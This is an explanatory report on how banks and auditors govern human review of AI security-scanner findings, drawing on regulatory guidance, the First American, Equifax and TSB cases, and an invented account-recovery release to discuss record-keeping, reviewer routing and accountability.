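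Before using AI on a client's data, the assessor should explain which tasks it will perform, how the company protects the data and what models it uses, and should obtain the client's consent. The explanation should include an assurance that a human assessor reviews and approves every AI output. The company should also document:

- the tasks it gives to AI, and how it configures and tests each tool
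- its criteria for choosing tools
- the types of evidence each tool may process
- how it stores, protects and deletes client data, which it should not use to train AI without explicit permission.

If a bank uses AI to monitor its own compliance, the assessor cannot rely on that AI's assessment of the evidence. The assessor must take independent samples, examine systems and interview staff. A release manager may accept a clean scan, but the assessor should not rely on it alone. But assessments and releases follow different schedules, so the assessor may arrive months after the account-recovery feature went live.

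### How auditors decide what to review

Company audits also depend on a professional's signature. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has gone further than the card industry in working out how much AI output a person needs to check. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from the professional body ACCA, describes the FRC's work on generative and agentic AI as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says this work creates no new auditing standards.

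The Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) separates the risk that an output is wrong from the risk that someone misuses a correct one. In one of its examples, an auditor asks a tool to summarise the lease clauses in a set of contracts, then treats the result as a summary of the contracts as a whole. A release manager who reads "nothing high or critical still open" as a statement about the whole feature makes the same mistake.

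Reviewers should have the skills to spot likely errors and should watch for automation bias. They may need to form their own view first, then compare it with the tool's output. How much they review depends on how well the tool performed in testing, how the firm will use the output, and how much harm an unnoticed error could do.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the required human review can differ. In the first, a tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. The audit firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes, because it doubts that current models are consistent enough for the summary to replace them. In the second, a tool scores a company's contracts for the risk of misstated revenue, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. Nobody checks each score. Instead, the firm relies on its earlier tests of the tool on many kinds of contract, and tells auditors to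 watch for signs that low-scoring contracts are riskier than scored.

A "no issue" verdict from a security scanner resembles a low-scoring contract because both lead people to look elsewhere. By the auditors' reasoning, a bank could leave most clean verdicts unread if it had measured how often the scanner misses flaws and had other tests to fall back on. This is more practical than having a person approve every output. The analogy is limited, though, because an audit aims for reasonable assurance about the accounts as a whole, which can survive some small errors, whereas one missed flaw in account recovery may be enough to allow a theft. The board-minutes approach suits account recovery better, with someone examining the design and the running system directly.

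### What a useful record contains

Auditors also have the most developed guidance on recording the use of AI. The Financial Reporting Council's *AI in audit* (2025) divides the documents between a central file and a file for each audit. The central file records how a tool works, when it is suitable and why the firm trusts it. The audit file records the versions of the tool and model, the settings, the data and prompts, why the team thought the tool was appropriate, and how the team used the output. It also includes evidence that the firm approved the tool, unless the approval covers every audit. The Council does not treat this as a checklist, and warns that too much documentation takes time away from more useful work.

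A bank could copy this division by describing the scanner once and limiting each release record to details specific to that release. Several fields need care when the tool is a language model.

The inputs field should list what the tool did not read as well as what it did, because a list of the supplied files looks complete to anyone who does not know the system. To find what is missing, someone has to compare that list with a map of the live services.

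The bank should store the raw output in full, including clean verdicts. Tickets are no substitute, because the verdict on session expiry never became a ticket. The bank also can't count on recreating the output later, because scans vary. The audit regulator lets the team judge whether to document every run or only the last, but the bank should keep them all. Because results vary between runs, a developer under pressure could rescan until the tool reported fewer problems, and the final report alone would not show this.

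The reviewer should record, in their own words, what they checked independently of the AI tool. An entry drafted by the tool shows little about the reviewer's own checks.

These fields rest on duties of very different strength:

| Field | Nearest duty or guidance | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, model and version | UK audit regulator's documentation guidance | Guidance for auditors, which a bank may borrow |
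| Inputs and prompts | The same guidance; the PCI council's AI principles | Guidance |
| Raw output | New York's retention rule, if the output supports the annual certification; the EU's rule on recording detected vulnerabilities | Binding, but the EU rule does not cover clean verdicts |
| Independent checks | PCI DSS 6.2.3.1, for manual code reviews | Contractual |
| Changes made | PCI DSS 6.5.1, for changes to live systems | Contractual |
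| Reasons | PCI DSS 6.5.1, for changes to live systems | Contractual |
| Name and authority | PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 and 6.5.1 | Contractual |
| Time | PCI DSS 6.2.3.1, which requires approval before release | Contractual |

The card standard supports more of the record's fields than any regulator's text does, but even it requires a reason only for a change. US examiners may also consider a bank's documentation under the OCC's optional framework. None of these texts clearly requires the engineer to explain why a finding was a false positive, although mistaken dismissals can go uncorrected.

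New York has the clearest rule on how long to keep the evidence. Section 500.17 of its cybersecurity regulation requires firms to keep the records and data supporting their annual certification for five years, available for the Department of Financial Services to examine. The five-year figure is from the New York State Bar Association's summary of the original regulation, which the department has since amended. If a bank relied on an October 2026 scan for the certification it files in 2027, it would need to keep the scan record until 2032.

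The retention rule does not prescribe what a review record contains. A bank could record only "approved" and keep that record for five years, but it would have trouble if an examiner asked how the record supported a claim that the bank had tested its systems properly.

### Two records of the same release

A full record and a bare record of the account-recovery release might look like this. The case is invented, including the names, dates and version numbers.

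| Field | Full record | Bare record |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Code scanner 4.1, with the language model approved on 1 September 2026 | None |
| Inputs | Read: app code of 12 October and two design documents. Not read: code of the older session service | None |
| Raw output | One run, stored in full: 39 weaknesses and one "no issue" verdict, on session expiry | None |
| Independent checks | Security engineer tried to reproduce all 39 weaknesses. Second developer read the patches. Nobody tested session expiry or repeated the attacks after the repairs | None |
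| Changes made | 15 findings dismissed, six ratings lowered, 19 weaknesses repaired, five accepted | None |
| Reasons | One per decision. Example: finding 12 is a false positive because a gateway blocks the sixth passcode guess; test log attached | None |
| Name and authority | Ruth Calloway, release manager, who may approve or block any release of the app | "rcalloway" |
| Time | Opened 14 October 2026, 14:05; decided 15:50 | 14 October 2026, 15:50 |
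| Decision | Held until a tester checks session expiry on two phones | "Approved" |

The bare record proves that somebody using Calloway's account approved the release at ten to four, but not that she or anyone else opened the report. It might be enough to show that an authorised person approved the change, but an assessor who wanted evidence of a manual code review would need something more.

The full record proves more, though much of it is still self-reported. A developer can write "read the patches" after scrolling past them. The test log is better evidence, because an auditor can repeat the test and see whether the gateway blocks the sixth guess. The opening time also helps a little. If Calloway had opened the file at 15:48, the record would show two minutes of apparent review instead of an hour and three-quarters.

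Two entries in the full record also show Calloway, before she decides on the release, that the tool never read the session service and that nobody tested session expiry. She could still approve, but the record would then show that she knew about both gaps. Some firms may prefer the bare version for that reason. A detailed record also lists weaknesses that the bank has accepted, so the bank should restrict who can read it.

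## Who should review which finding?

The choice of reviewer should depend mainly on what the affected system does for customers. If a bank assigns reviewers by the AI tool's severity ratings instead, no expert will see a flaw that the tool wrongly cleared. This is how the "no issue" verdict on session expiry ended up in an appendix in the account-recovery case.

Reviewer routing comes down to five choices:

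1. What triggers a review. A bank may send people only the reported weaknesses, or the clean verdicts as well.
2. What skills and independence the reviewer needs. Someone who can reproduce a flaw may not know what data the system holds.
3. How soon the reviewer must respond.
4. Who can overrule the reviewer, and whether they have to give a reason.
5. What happens if nobody responds. The finding can go to someone more senior, block the release or sit in a queue.

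Regulators largely let firms decide who reviews which finding, although some rules, such as the EU's separation of duties, limit who may approve a change. Two well-known failures at financial companies, both older than today's AI tools, show how much these decisions matter.

### First American: the finding went to the wrong people

First American, a large US title insurer, protects property buyers and lenders against defects in ownership. Its EaglePro application let staff email links to documents from a property sale. Each link contained a document number, and anyone who changed a digit could open a different document without logging in. The flaw dated from 2014 and exposed more than 800 million document images, some showing Social Security numbers and bank details.

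The company's own testers found the flaw five months before the public learned of it. The timeline below draws on the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Statement of Charges and Notice of Hearing* (2020) and Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Charges Issuer for Inadequate Cybersecurity Disclosure Controls* (2021). The first contains allegations that the company later settled, and the second is a law firm's summary of the Securities and Exchange Commission's findings.

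- 17 December 2018: A tester emailed EaglePro's developers about the flaw during a penetration test. Their manager replied that they should address it "as soon as possible".
- 11 January 2019: The testers circulated their final report, which rated the flaw medium. Company policy allowed 45 days to repair a medium flaw, or until 25 February. The head of the testing team accidentally entered it in the tracking system as low, which allowed 90 days, or until 11 April.
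- Soon afterwards: The company made a new employee with little security experience responsible for the repair. The employee received a list of mostly minor flaws but never the report.
- 11 April: The 90 days ran out. Nobody had repaired the flaw or asked the chief information security officer to accept the risk.
- 24 May: A journalist told the company about the flaw and published a story. Only then did the security chief learn of the January report. The chief information officer heard a day later, according to Carrier Management (2021).
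- 28 May: The company told investors that there was no preliminary indication of large-scale unauthorised access. The chief executive and finance chief still did not know about the January report, although the security and information chiefs had been in meetings with them for days.

The clerical error doubled the time allowed, but it does not explain why the flaw was still there in late May, six weeks after the longer deadline. The tracking system recorded the deadline, but apparently nothing happened when it passed. An automatic message to the security chief on 12 April could have got the flaw repaired before the journalist called.

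The medium rating was also wrong. It rested on a belief that EaglePro could not transmit sensitive data. The testers had opened ten exposed documents and found nothing sensitive in them. They strongly recommended that the application team investigate further, but the team did not. In April 2018, managers had told the board that 30% of a random sample of 1,000 documents not marked as sensitive did contain sensitive data. If the exposed documents had the same rate, ten chosen at random would all be harmless only about 3% of the time, so the testers either were very unlucky or opened an unrepresentative ten.

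According to New York's charges, the application team knew that EaglePro could send out highly sensitive documents, but the staff responsible for its security testified that they did not know this. The testers understood the flaw and the application team understood the data, but nobody who understood both set the rating. A similar split is likely with an AI scanner, which may describe a flaw accurately without having information about the data in the affected system.

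Two regulators took action against First American. In June 2021 the SEC (2021) announced a $487,616 penalty for inadequate disclosure controls, the procedures that get important information to the people who report to investors. The SEC described senior management as "completely unaware" of the flaw. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings. On 27 November 2023 it also agreed to pay New York $1 million and, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported, to take remedial measures.

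The two settlements penalised the company for what it told investors and how it protected documents, not for sending findings to the wrong people. According to Fava, Falcon and Hasler in *Cyber(in)security*, New York originally alleged violations of six provisions of its cybersecurity regulation, but the consent order rested on two, which cover security policies and access controls.

### Equifax: there was no finding to route

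On 8 March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, open-source software for building web applications. The credit bureau Equifax used Struts in a website where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. *Data Protection*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes what went wrong.

Equifax circulated the warning to its systems administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so it never reached the people responsible for installing the patch. About a week later the company scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan did not detect it on the dispute website. Attackers had already found the flaw there on 10 March with their own scan. They began stealing data on 13 May, and Equifax did not notice until 29 July. That October the company put the number of affected US consumers at 145.5 million, and it later identified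 more.

The outdated mailing list was a routing failure, and a correct list might have prevented the theft. But the warning was about software that Equifax used somewhere, and it didn't identify the dispute website. The scan should have shown that the dispute website used that software, but it reported nothing, so there was no finding about the website to send to any reviewer.

First American misrouted a finding, while Equifax was missing one. A bank can correct a misrouted finding by sending it to someone else, since the information is already in its records. To discover a missing finding, the bank has to look again in a different way, such as with another tool, a complete software inventory or a manual test.

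In the account-recovery case, the tool missed the flaw, as Equifax's scan did, but its wrong "no issue" verdict was a written statement that a specialist could have tested. If the tool had not mentioned session expiry, there would have been no verdict to send to a specialist. A bank should therefore have its scanner list what it examined and cleared, as well as the problems it found.

### The trouble with the AI's own severity rating

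When experts are scarce and findings are routed by the tool's severity rating, experts may never see a flaw that the tool rates too low or reports as no issue. They review the findings rated critical, and the rest go to whoever is free or to nobody. Overrated flaws are less of a problem, because an expert reviews them and lowers the rating, losing an hour.

Having experts review only the high-rated findings also distorts what a bank learns about its tool. Because only high ratings get corrected, after a year the bank's records would make the tool seem to err only by rating flaws too high. Anthropic's published check of severity ratings has the same limitation. It covered flaws that its model had already rated high or critical, so it could reveal overrating but not underrating.

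First American's human testers made a mistaken rating that had a similar effect. An AI tool can repeat such a mistake across every system it scans. NCC Group's *AI Security in Financial Services* advises that approval requirements "should operate independently of model recommendations". NCC Group is a security consultancy that sells this kind of advice, but the risk of repeated mistakes supports it. Reviewers can use a rating to decide which finding to open first, but the rating should not determine whether a finding is reviewed at all.

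FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, gives voluntary advice in *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*. It recommends giving more weight to flaws that outsiders can reach, even if they look hard to exploit. It advises firms not to rely only on CVSS, a standard ten-point severity scale, and to cut repair deadlines from weeks to days. It also recommends automating prioritisation so that the most severe findings reach the right teams immediately.

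A bank that distrusts the tool's ratings can still automate routing if the routing software takes its information from elsewhere. The software could look up the affected system in the bank's inventory, find that customers use it to log in, and assign a login specialist. This would require a real-time inventory of systems and their connections, which the same advisory recommends keeping.

A second advisory, FS-ISAC's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Detection & Remediation Perspectives on Third Parties*, lists questions for banks to ask their suppliers. It says a strong answer includes human-in-the-loop validation for high-risk findings and a way to assess both false positives and false negatives. Warning signs include blind trust in AI outputs and no prioritisation beyond severity scores. The advisory does not define "high-risk", so a supplier could let the AI tool decide which findings are high-risk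 and have people validate only those, which would bring back the original weakness. A bank should ask who or what makes that decision.

### Other ways to choose the reviewer

A bank could route findings by the importance of the system they affect. Every finding about account recovery would go to a senior reviewer, whatever its rating, because the feature controls access to customers' money. The bank could base importance on its risk tiers, such as those the OCC suggests. But a bank can also misjudge importance. Fava and colleagues note that First American, in its own risk assessment, wrongly classified EaglePro as containing no private information. Still, a bank has far fewer systems than findings, so people can check each system's classification and correct it once. They should also look at what depends on each system. For example, every customer login relies on the older session service,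 which might otherwise seem like a minor internal component.

Random sampling of cleared items is cheaper, but it is better for measuring a tool than for protecting a particular release. Suppose a bank's scanner returns 500 clean verdicts in a quarter, ten of them wrong, and a specialist tests 50 chosen at random. The sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. If the specialist recognises it, the bank learns that its tool clears real flaws and can investigate. On average, though, the sample misses nine of the ten errors, and the verdict on session expiry would have had a one-in-ten chance of being selected.

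Mandatory specialist review is the most direct protection for login and payments. An authentication expert examines every change to login, sessions or account recovery, and a payments expert examines every change to how money moves. They do this even if the tool reports nothing, so they can also catch problems the tool missed. The specialist starts from what the feature must do and checks, for example, whether a password reset logs out every other device. But few people have these skills, and a bank that sends them every minor change will soon have a queue.

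Escalation on disagreement sends a finding to a more senior person when two opinions differ. In the account-recovery case, whenever the security engineer disagreed with the tool, it was because the tool seemed to overstate the risk. Escalating those disagreements would guard against a hasty dismissal, but it would not have applied to session expiry, on which nobody had offered a second opinion. A second AI scanner might not have helped, since it would probably have produced the same result if given the same incomplete code. The method is more useful for catching clerical errors. At First American, software that compared the report with the tracking system would have found "medium" in one and "low" in the other.

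Specialist review should probably be mandatory for a customer-facing login feature, with the system's importance determining which features require it. Reviewers can sample findings from less important systems and escalate disputes in either case. Someone must also be responsible for the deadline for fixing each finding. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, says in *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) that most institutions have "no clear owner for how quickly something gets fixed" and no way to triage the volume of findings that the new models produce.

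### What financial firms have published

*Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a JPMorganChase AI tool for threat modelling that turns a design diagram into a description of the system, then into a list of threats. The threat modeller can view and change the output along the way, including the list of components that the analysis will cover, so a reviewer can correct the scope before the tool looks for threats. In the account-recovery case, someone who knew the bank's systems could have added the older session service at that point.

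The bank tested Auspex on eight of its own systems and sent each result to the expert who had already modelled that system by hand. These experts were about as well qualified to review the results as anyone the bank could have found. They judged 85 of the 246 threats, or 35%, to be false positives. For 16 of those 85, the same expert also agreed that the threat was realistic. Perhaps the attack was plausible in general but could not work on that system, which only someone familiar with the system would know. Auspex ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so current tools may do much better.

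The test did not measure how many threats the tool missed. Comparing its results with the earlier models made by the bank's experts might have given some idea, but the experts did not work to a common standard, so Crossman and colleagues could not use those models to judge the tool's results. The experts could also correct the tool's classification of each threat, for example from tampering to spoofing, but they made no changes for seven of the eight systems. Crossman and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifications were good, but reviewers who accepted the tool's suggestions without much thought would have produced the same result.

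Exeter Finance, a car-loan company, has published rules for handling security alerts, which is a different task. One of its engineers and a colleague from the food company Tyson described them at a conference in March 2026, according to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026). The AI assistant gathers evidence and drafts summaries. Under the "no gate, no action" policy, it cannot respond to an alert until an analyst approves. Under "no citations, no trust", it must support each claim with specific evidence. The presenters reported that the average time to detect a threat fell by 36%.

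The rule about evidence might help with a clean verdict from a code scanner, though the rule about actions would not. To support "no issue" on session expiry, the scanner would have had to cite the code that ends sessions on other devices. It had never received that code, so a reviewer who followed the citation would have found only the code that ends the session on the customer's own phone.

### A routing table for the 40 findings

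The table below applies these ideas to the account-recovery feature. The security engineer still triages the 39 reported weaknesses first. A login specialist from outside the app's team then reviews every confirmed weakness and the clean verdict. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Finding | Number | Next reviewer | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the tool, and the engineer agrees | 8 | Login specialist | One working day | The release stays blocked |
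| Rated high or critical by the tool, but the engineer lowers the rating | 6 | Login specialist, who settles the rating | Two working days | The tool's higher rating stands |
| Confirmed, with a lower rating from the tool | 10 | Login specialist | Five working days | The head of application security takes over |
| Dismissed by the engineer as a false positive or duplicate | 15 | A second security engineer | Five working days | The finding reopens |
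| "No issue" on session expiry | 1 | Login specialist, who tests it on two phones | Before release | The release stays blocked |

The login specialist also checks the scan's scope against a map of the live services. This check isn't tied to any one finding, so a process built entirely on tickets would leave it out.

Only the head of application security can overrule the specialist, and must give a written reason. The release manager cannot, because they are under pressure to launch on time. The manager responsible for the app still signs any risk acceptances.

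No one can close a finding by ignoring it. At First American, by contrast, the deadline passed and the flaw stayed open to the public. A specialist on holiday could hold up a launch, however, so the bank needs a deputy with the same skills.

### Reviewer hours under two policies

To estimate the extra work this would create, we assume that triage takes one hour per reported weakness, a specialist's review takes one hour per confirmed weakness, and checking a dismissal takes 20 minutes. We also assume that testing the clean verdict and comparing the scan's scope with the live services take two hours each. A bank should replace these assumptions with its own figures.

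Under the severity policy, the specialist sees only confirmed weaknesses that the tool rated high or critical. The importance policy follows the routing table.

| Task | Severity policy (hours) | Importance policy (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer triages 39 reported weaknesses | 39 | 39 |
| Specialist reviews 14 that the tool rated high or critical | 14 | 14 |
| Specialist reviews 10 with lower ratings | 0 | 10 |
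| Second engineer checks 15 dismissals | 0 | 5 |
| Specialist tests the "no issue" verdict | 0 | 2 |
| Specialist compares the scope with the live services | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 72 |
| Does anyone review the wrong "no issue" verdict? | No | Yes |

The importance policy takes 19 more hours than the severity policy, an increase of 36%. Only four of those hours go to the clean verdict and the scope, the two checks that could reveal the session flaw. A bank without the hours for the full policy could add just these two checks to the severity policy, for a total of 57 hours. Someone would then look at session expiry, though there would still be some risk that a weakness had been wrongly dismissed or underrated.

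The specialist must run the test rather than only read the tool's explanation, which might persuade them even if it is wrong. In experiments, reviewers sometimes agree with wrong AI advice.

The totals also depend on the number of clean verdicts. The invented scan returned one, but a tool that listed everything it had cleared might return 300. At two hours each, testing them all would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of one specialist's time. The bank would have to fully test the verdicts on login, sessions and payments, and only a sample of the rest.

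## Who answers for a wrong finding?

A financial firm answers to its regulator for a wrong finding, whether a person or a tool produced it. In the United Kingdom, regulators can also fine a senior executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The tool's supplier usually answers only to its customer, and only as far as the contract allows.

Suppose a month after the bank releases the account-recovery feature, a thief uses the session flaw to empty several accounts. The security engineer had triaged every weakness they received. The release manager had signed off on a summary that was accurate but incomplete. The executives above them had never heard of session expiry. No regulator can fine the scanner, even though all of these people relied, directly or indirectly, on a scan that wrongly reported no issue.

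### The UK's senior managers

Since March 2016, UK banks have had to divide their main responsibilities among named senior managers and give each a written statement of what they are responsible for. Under these rules, "senior manager" covers top executives and some directors, so the release manager would almost certainly not be one.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a senior manager on two grounds. The first is that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The second is that the manager broke a conduct rule, such as the duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. On either ground, a missed flaw is not enough by itself, because the regulator has to show that the manager's own conduct fell short.

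Several executives might have to answer for the session flaw. UK regulators have declined to create a separate senior manager role for AI, so Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology, and the chief risk officer, who runs risk controls. But the law firm doubts that other senior managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to those two. The head of retail banking, whose customers lost money, might also have to explain why the feature went live.

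It is less clear what steps would have been reasonable. Addleshaw Goddard infers from past cases that managers should think carefully about what an AI tool is for, know what it depends on, check how their firm tested and approved it, and monitor how well it works. The law firm also describes a harder case, in which a manager approves a tool that did well in a pilot, after being told that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool then gives 95% of customers the same result as before, much faster, but fails the other 5% badly. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the current rules.

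In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI. The FCA has since published several documents that bear on the question:

- In July, the Mills Review of AI in retail finance left the senior managers regime unchanged. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.
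- In September, the FCA described what firms had told it about using frontier AI to find vulnerabilities. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists the questions it wants firms to consider, which include who owns decisions about this use of AI and whether people with cyber, technology and business experience assess the output. The FCA stated that the document contains no new rules, guidance or expectations.
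- In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it reveals little about what the regulator expects.
- In November, the FCA reminded firms using agentic AI that their regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

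An executive who reads all four will know that they remain responsible, but not how much checking is enough.

The regime is also changing. Most of the first reforms took effect on 24 April 2026 (CMS, *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead*), and a second phase needs an Act of Parliament. In October the regulators proposed to cut the number of roles that need enhanced checks (Bank of England, *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime*, 2026). A bank that makes a particular executive responsible for its scanner should therefore check whether that role will remain within the regime.

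### TSB and the supplier's letter

The most useful precedent is an IT failure at the British bank TSB that did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its 5.2 million customers' data from a system run by Lloyds, its former owner, to a new one. The data arrived safely, but the new system did not work properly. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in all 550 branches, and TSB took until December to return to normal.

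SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, built and ran the new system with 85 subcontractors. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was the senior manager responsible for the relationship with SABIS. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him, and its *Final Notice* (2023) describes how TSB satisfied itself that SABIS was ready.

Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had moved early and run into problems, some of them caused by defects that testing had missed. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest. On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident that the system would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. The letter also relied on confirmations from three critical subcontractors. A fourth confirmation arrived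 on 10 April. All but one of these assurances, counting SABIS's own, were given with tasks or tests still outstanding.

Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before the final decision, and did not check whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' statements critically. On 17 April he gave the board a written attestation with one paragraph about SABIS, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The letter was in an electronic data room, but not in the board's papers. The migration began three days later. Once it was complete, going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible.

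The bank also had a 972-page memo recommending the move, which included opinions from the risk function and internal audit, and more than 40 consultants' reports on the programme. But the PRA found that, on SABIS's readiness, the executives and the board relied on Abarca, who relied on the letter. The regulator described the letter and the subcontractors' confirmations as partly statements of "good intention or expectations" about work still to be done.

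On 13 April 2023, almost five years after the migration, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for breaking the conduct rule on reasonable steps. It started from £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and took off 30% because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. The PRA and FCA had already fined TSB £48.65 million, and the Bank of England reported that TSB had paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

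### What TSB suggests about a "no issue" verdict

The PRA has not applied this reasoning to an AI tool, so the comparison here is an inference. An executive who relies on an AI scan that found no problems is in a similar position to Abarca with his letter, because the assurance comes from outside, is stated confidently and depends on work the executive has not seen. Each of the PRA's main criticisms of Abarca has a rough equivalent for that executive.

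| What the PRA criticised at TSB | The equivalent for a clean scan (inference) |
|---|---|
| Abarca relied on the letter without further investigation or challenge | The executive accepts clean verdicts without asking what the tool read or whether anyone tests them |
| He did not seek further formal assurance about unfinished tests | The bank changes the code after the scan and does not scan it again |
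| TSB did not formally reassess SABIS after the early services had problems | The bank learns that the tool has missed flaws and keeps using it in the same way |
| The board got one paragraph and not the letter | Decision-makers get "nothing high or critical still open" without the scan's scope |

On this reading, an executive could not defend relying on the scanner just by showing that it came from a reputable supplier. The PRA did not accept proper contracts for TSB's subcontractors as a substitute for checking that they were ready. Saying that the scanner is an approved tool would probably be an equally weak answer.

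The comparison has limits, some of which would help the executive. Abarca was managing one very large project that the bank could not reverse, and the PRA judged him by the risk of that project. An executive may be responsible for hundreds of app releases a year and cannot personally examine each one. The reasonable step would probably be to set up a process in which someone tests clean verdicts on login and payments, and to check that the process works. If a specialist then skipped the test on one release, the executive would have a much better defence than if no process existed.

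The legal basis could also differ. Abarca's breach concerned the PRA's outsourcing rules, and a scanner the bank installs and runs itself may count as bought software rather than outsourcing. The PRA would then have to show that the bank broke a different requirement, such as one on risk controls. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

The wording of an AI verdict might make the executive's position harder. SABIS's letter mentioned unfinished tests, so a careful reader had something to question. An AI verdict of "no issue" sounds as if the check was completed, so it is easier to believe.

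### Boards, certificates and federal supervision

In the EU, Article 5 of DORA makes a firm's whole board (its "management body") ultimately responsible for technology risk. The board's duties include defining, approving and overseeing the firm's arrangements for managing that risk, setting clear roles, and approving the policy on using outside technology suppliers. Board members must also keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training.

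The directors do not have to read scan results. But if the bank has never decided who checks its scanner's clean results, the management body has left a gap in the roles it has to set. Article 50 lets supervisors penalise individual members of the management body, subject to national law, so a director's exposure to personal penalties may differ between Germany and Ireland, for example.

New York instead requires a covered firm's highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer to sign an annual compliance statement. Under section 500.17 of the state's cybersecurity regulation, the firm must either certify by 15 April each year that it materially complied during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. A firm that acknowledges non-compliance must identify the provisions concerned and, if it has not already fixed the problems, give a timetable for fixing them.

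The certificate covers compliance with the regulation, and a firm can comply while releasing software with serious flaws. If the account-recovery feature went live in New York in October 2026, the wrong "no issue" verdict would not by itself make the certificate due in April 2027 false. The signatories would have a problem if the bank had no working procedure for scanning its systems, or for manually reviewing those the scans did not cover. The security chief would therefore want to know before April whether a scan or manual review had covered the older session service.

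Federal banking supervisors act mainly against the bank. The interagency security guidelines require the board or one of its committees to approve and oversee the information security programme and to assign responsibility for carrying it out, but regulators enforce the guidelines against the bank. The agencies can also fine individual bankers or remove them from the industry, but removal requires evidence of personal dishonesty, or of wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Merely trusting a supplier's letter would probably not meet that test.

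The federal agencies still want senior people involved. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants boards and managers to be active in preventing cyber incidents, with oversight that depends on the bank's size and complexity. An opinion piece in American Banker about the model risk guidance asks whether a bank could name the one person, "not the committee", who is accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. The question is sensible, but it is the writer's own and does not reflect a federal rule. A UK bank is more likely to have an answer because it must keep a map of its senior managers' responsibilities.

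### What the supplier owes

A firm keeps its regulatory duties when it buys a service. Under DORA, firms that use outside technology services remain fully responsible for complying with the law. In TSB's case, SABIS was contractually responsible to the bank for its subcontractors' work, but the regulators still fined TSB for poor oversight. The PRA added that even with a good contract, the bank's actual oversight has to match what the contract intended.

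This matters to a growing number of firms. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of UK financial firms' high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on such suppliers (O'Hanlon, October 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

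The contract determines who bears the financial loss, and suppliers tend to limit their share. The usual cap is 12 months of fees, according to the American Banker piece. If the bank pays £200,000 a year for its scanner and the thief takes £3 million, the bank would recover less than 7% of the loss even if the supplier paid up to the cap.

The bank might recover nothing from the supplier, because it would first have to show that the supplier broke the contract. The scanner analysed the files the bank supplied. If the supplier promised only that, it could argue that it kept its promise and that the bank's engineer left out the session service. The bank's best reply would be that the tool should not have returned "no issue" on session expiry when it could see only part of the code. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on what the contract promised about accuracy, and few suppliers are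 likely to promise that their tool finds every flaw.

Insurance may not fill the gap. According to the same piece, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. But those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a bank robbed through its app would first claim on its cyber or crime insurance. The piece also cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. It reports that courts are placing liability on the organisation that deploys the AI, but does not name a case or quote a contract. This is limited evidence about security scanners, and a bank's lawyers would learn more from the bank's own contract.

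Banks may find it easier to negotiate for information than for a higher liability cap. A contract could require that the tool list every file and service it could not read, and that the supplier promptly tell customers when it learns of a type of flaw the tool misses. It could also let the bank test the tool on planted flaws and share the results with its own risk committee and supervisor. These terms would do more to prevent a theft than a larger payment afterwards, and would give a senior manager evidence of having taken reasonable steps.

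The Treasury Committee recommended that the UK bring the major AI and cloud providers under its regime for critical third parties, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Regulators could then supervise some suppliers directly, but a bank would still have to check whether a scan covered its own session service.

### Approve each output, or own the whole process?

Regulators themselves have begun to doubt that a person checking AI output is a good way to control it. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that this arrangement was under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. In May, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board,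 which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. (An earlier version of the article placed the second official at Iosco, the international body of securities regulators.)

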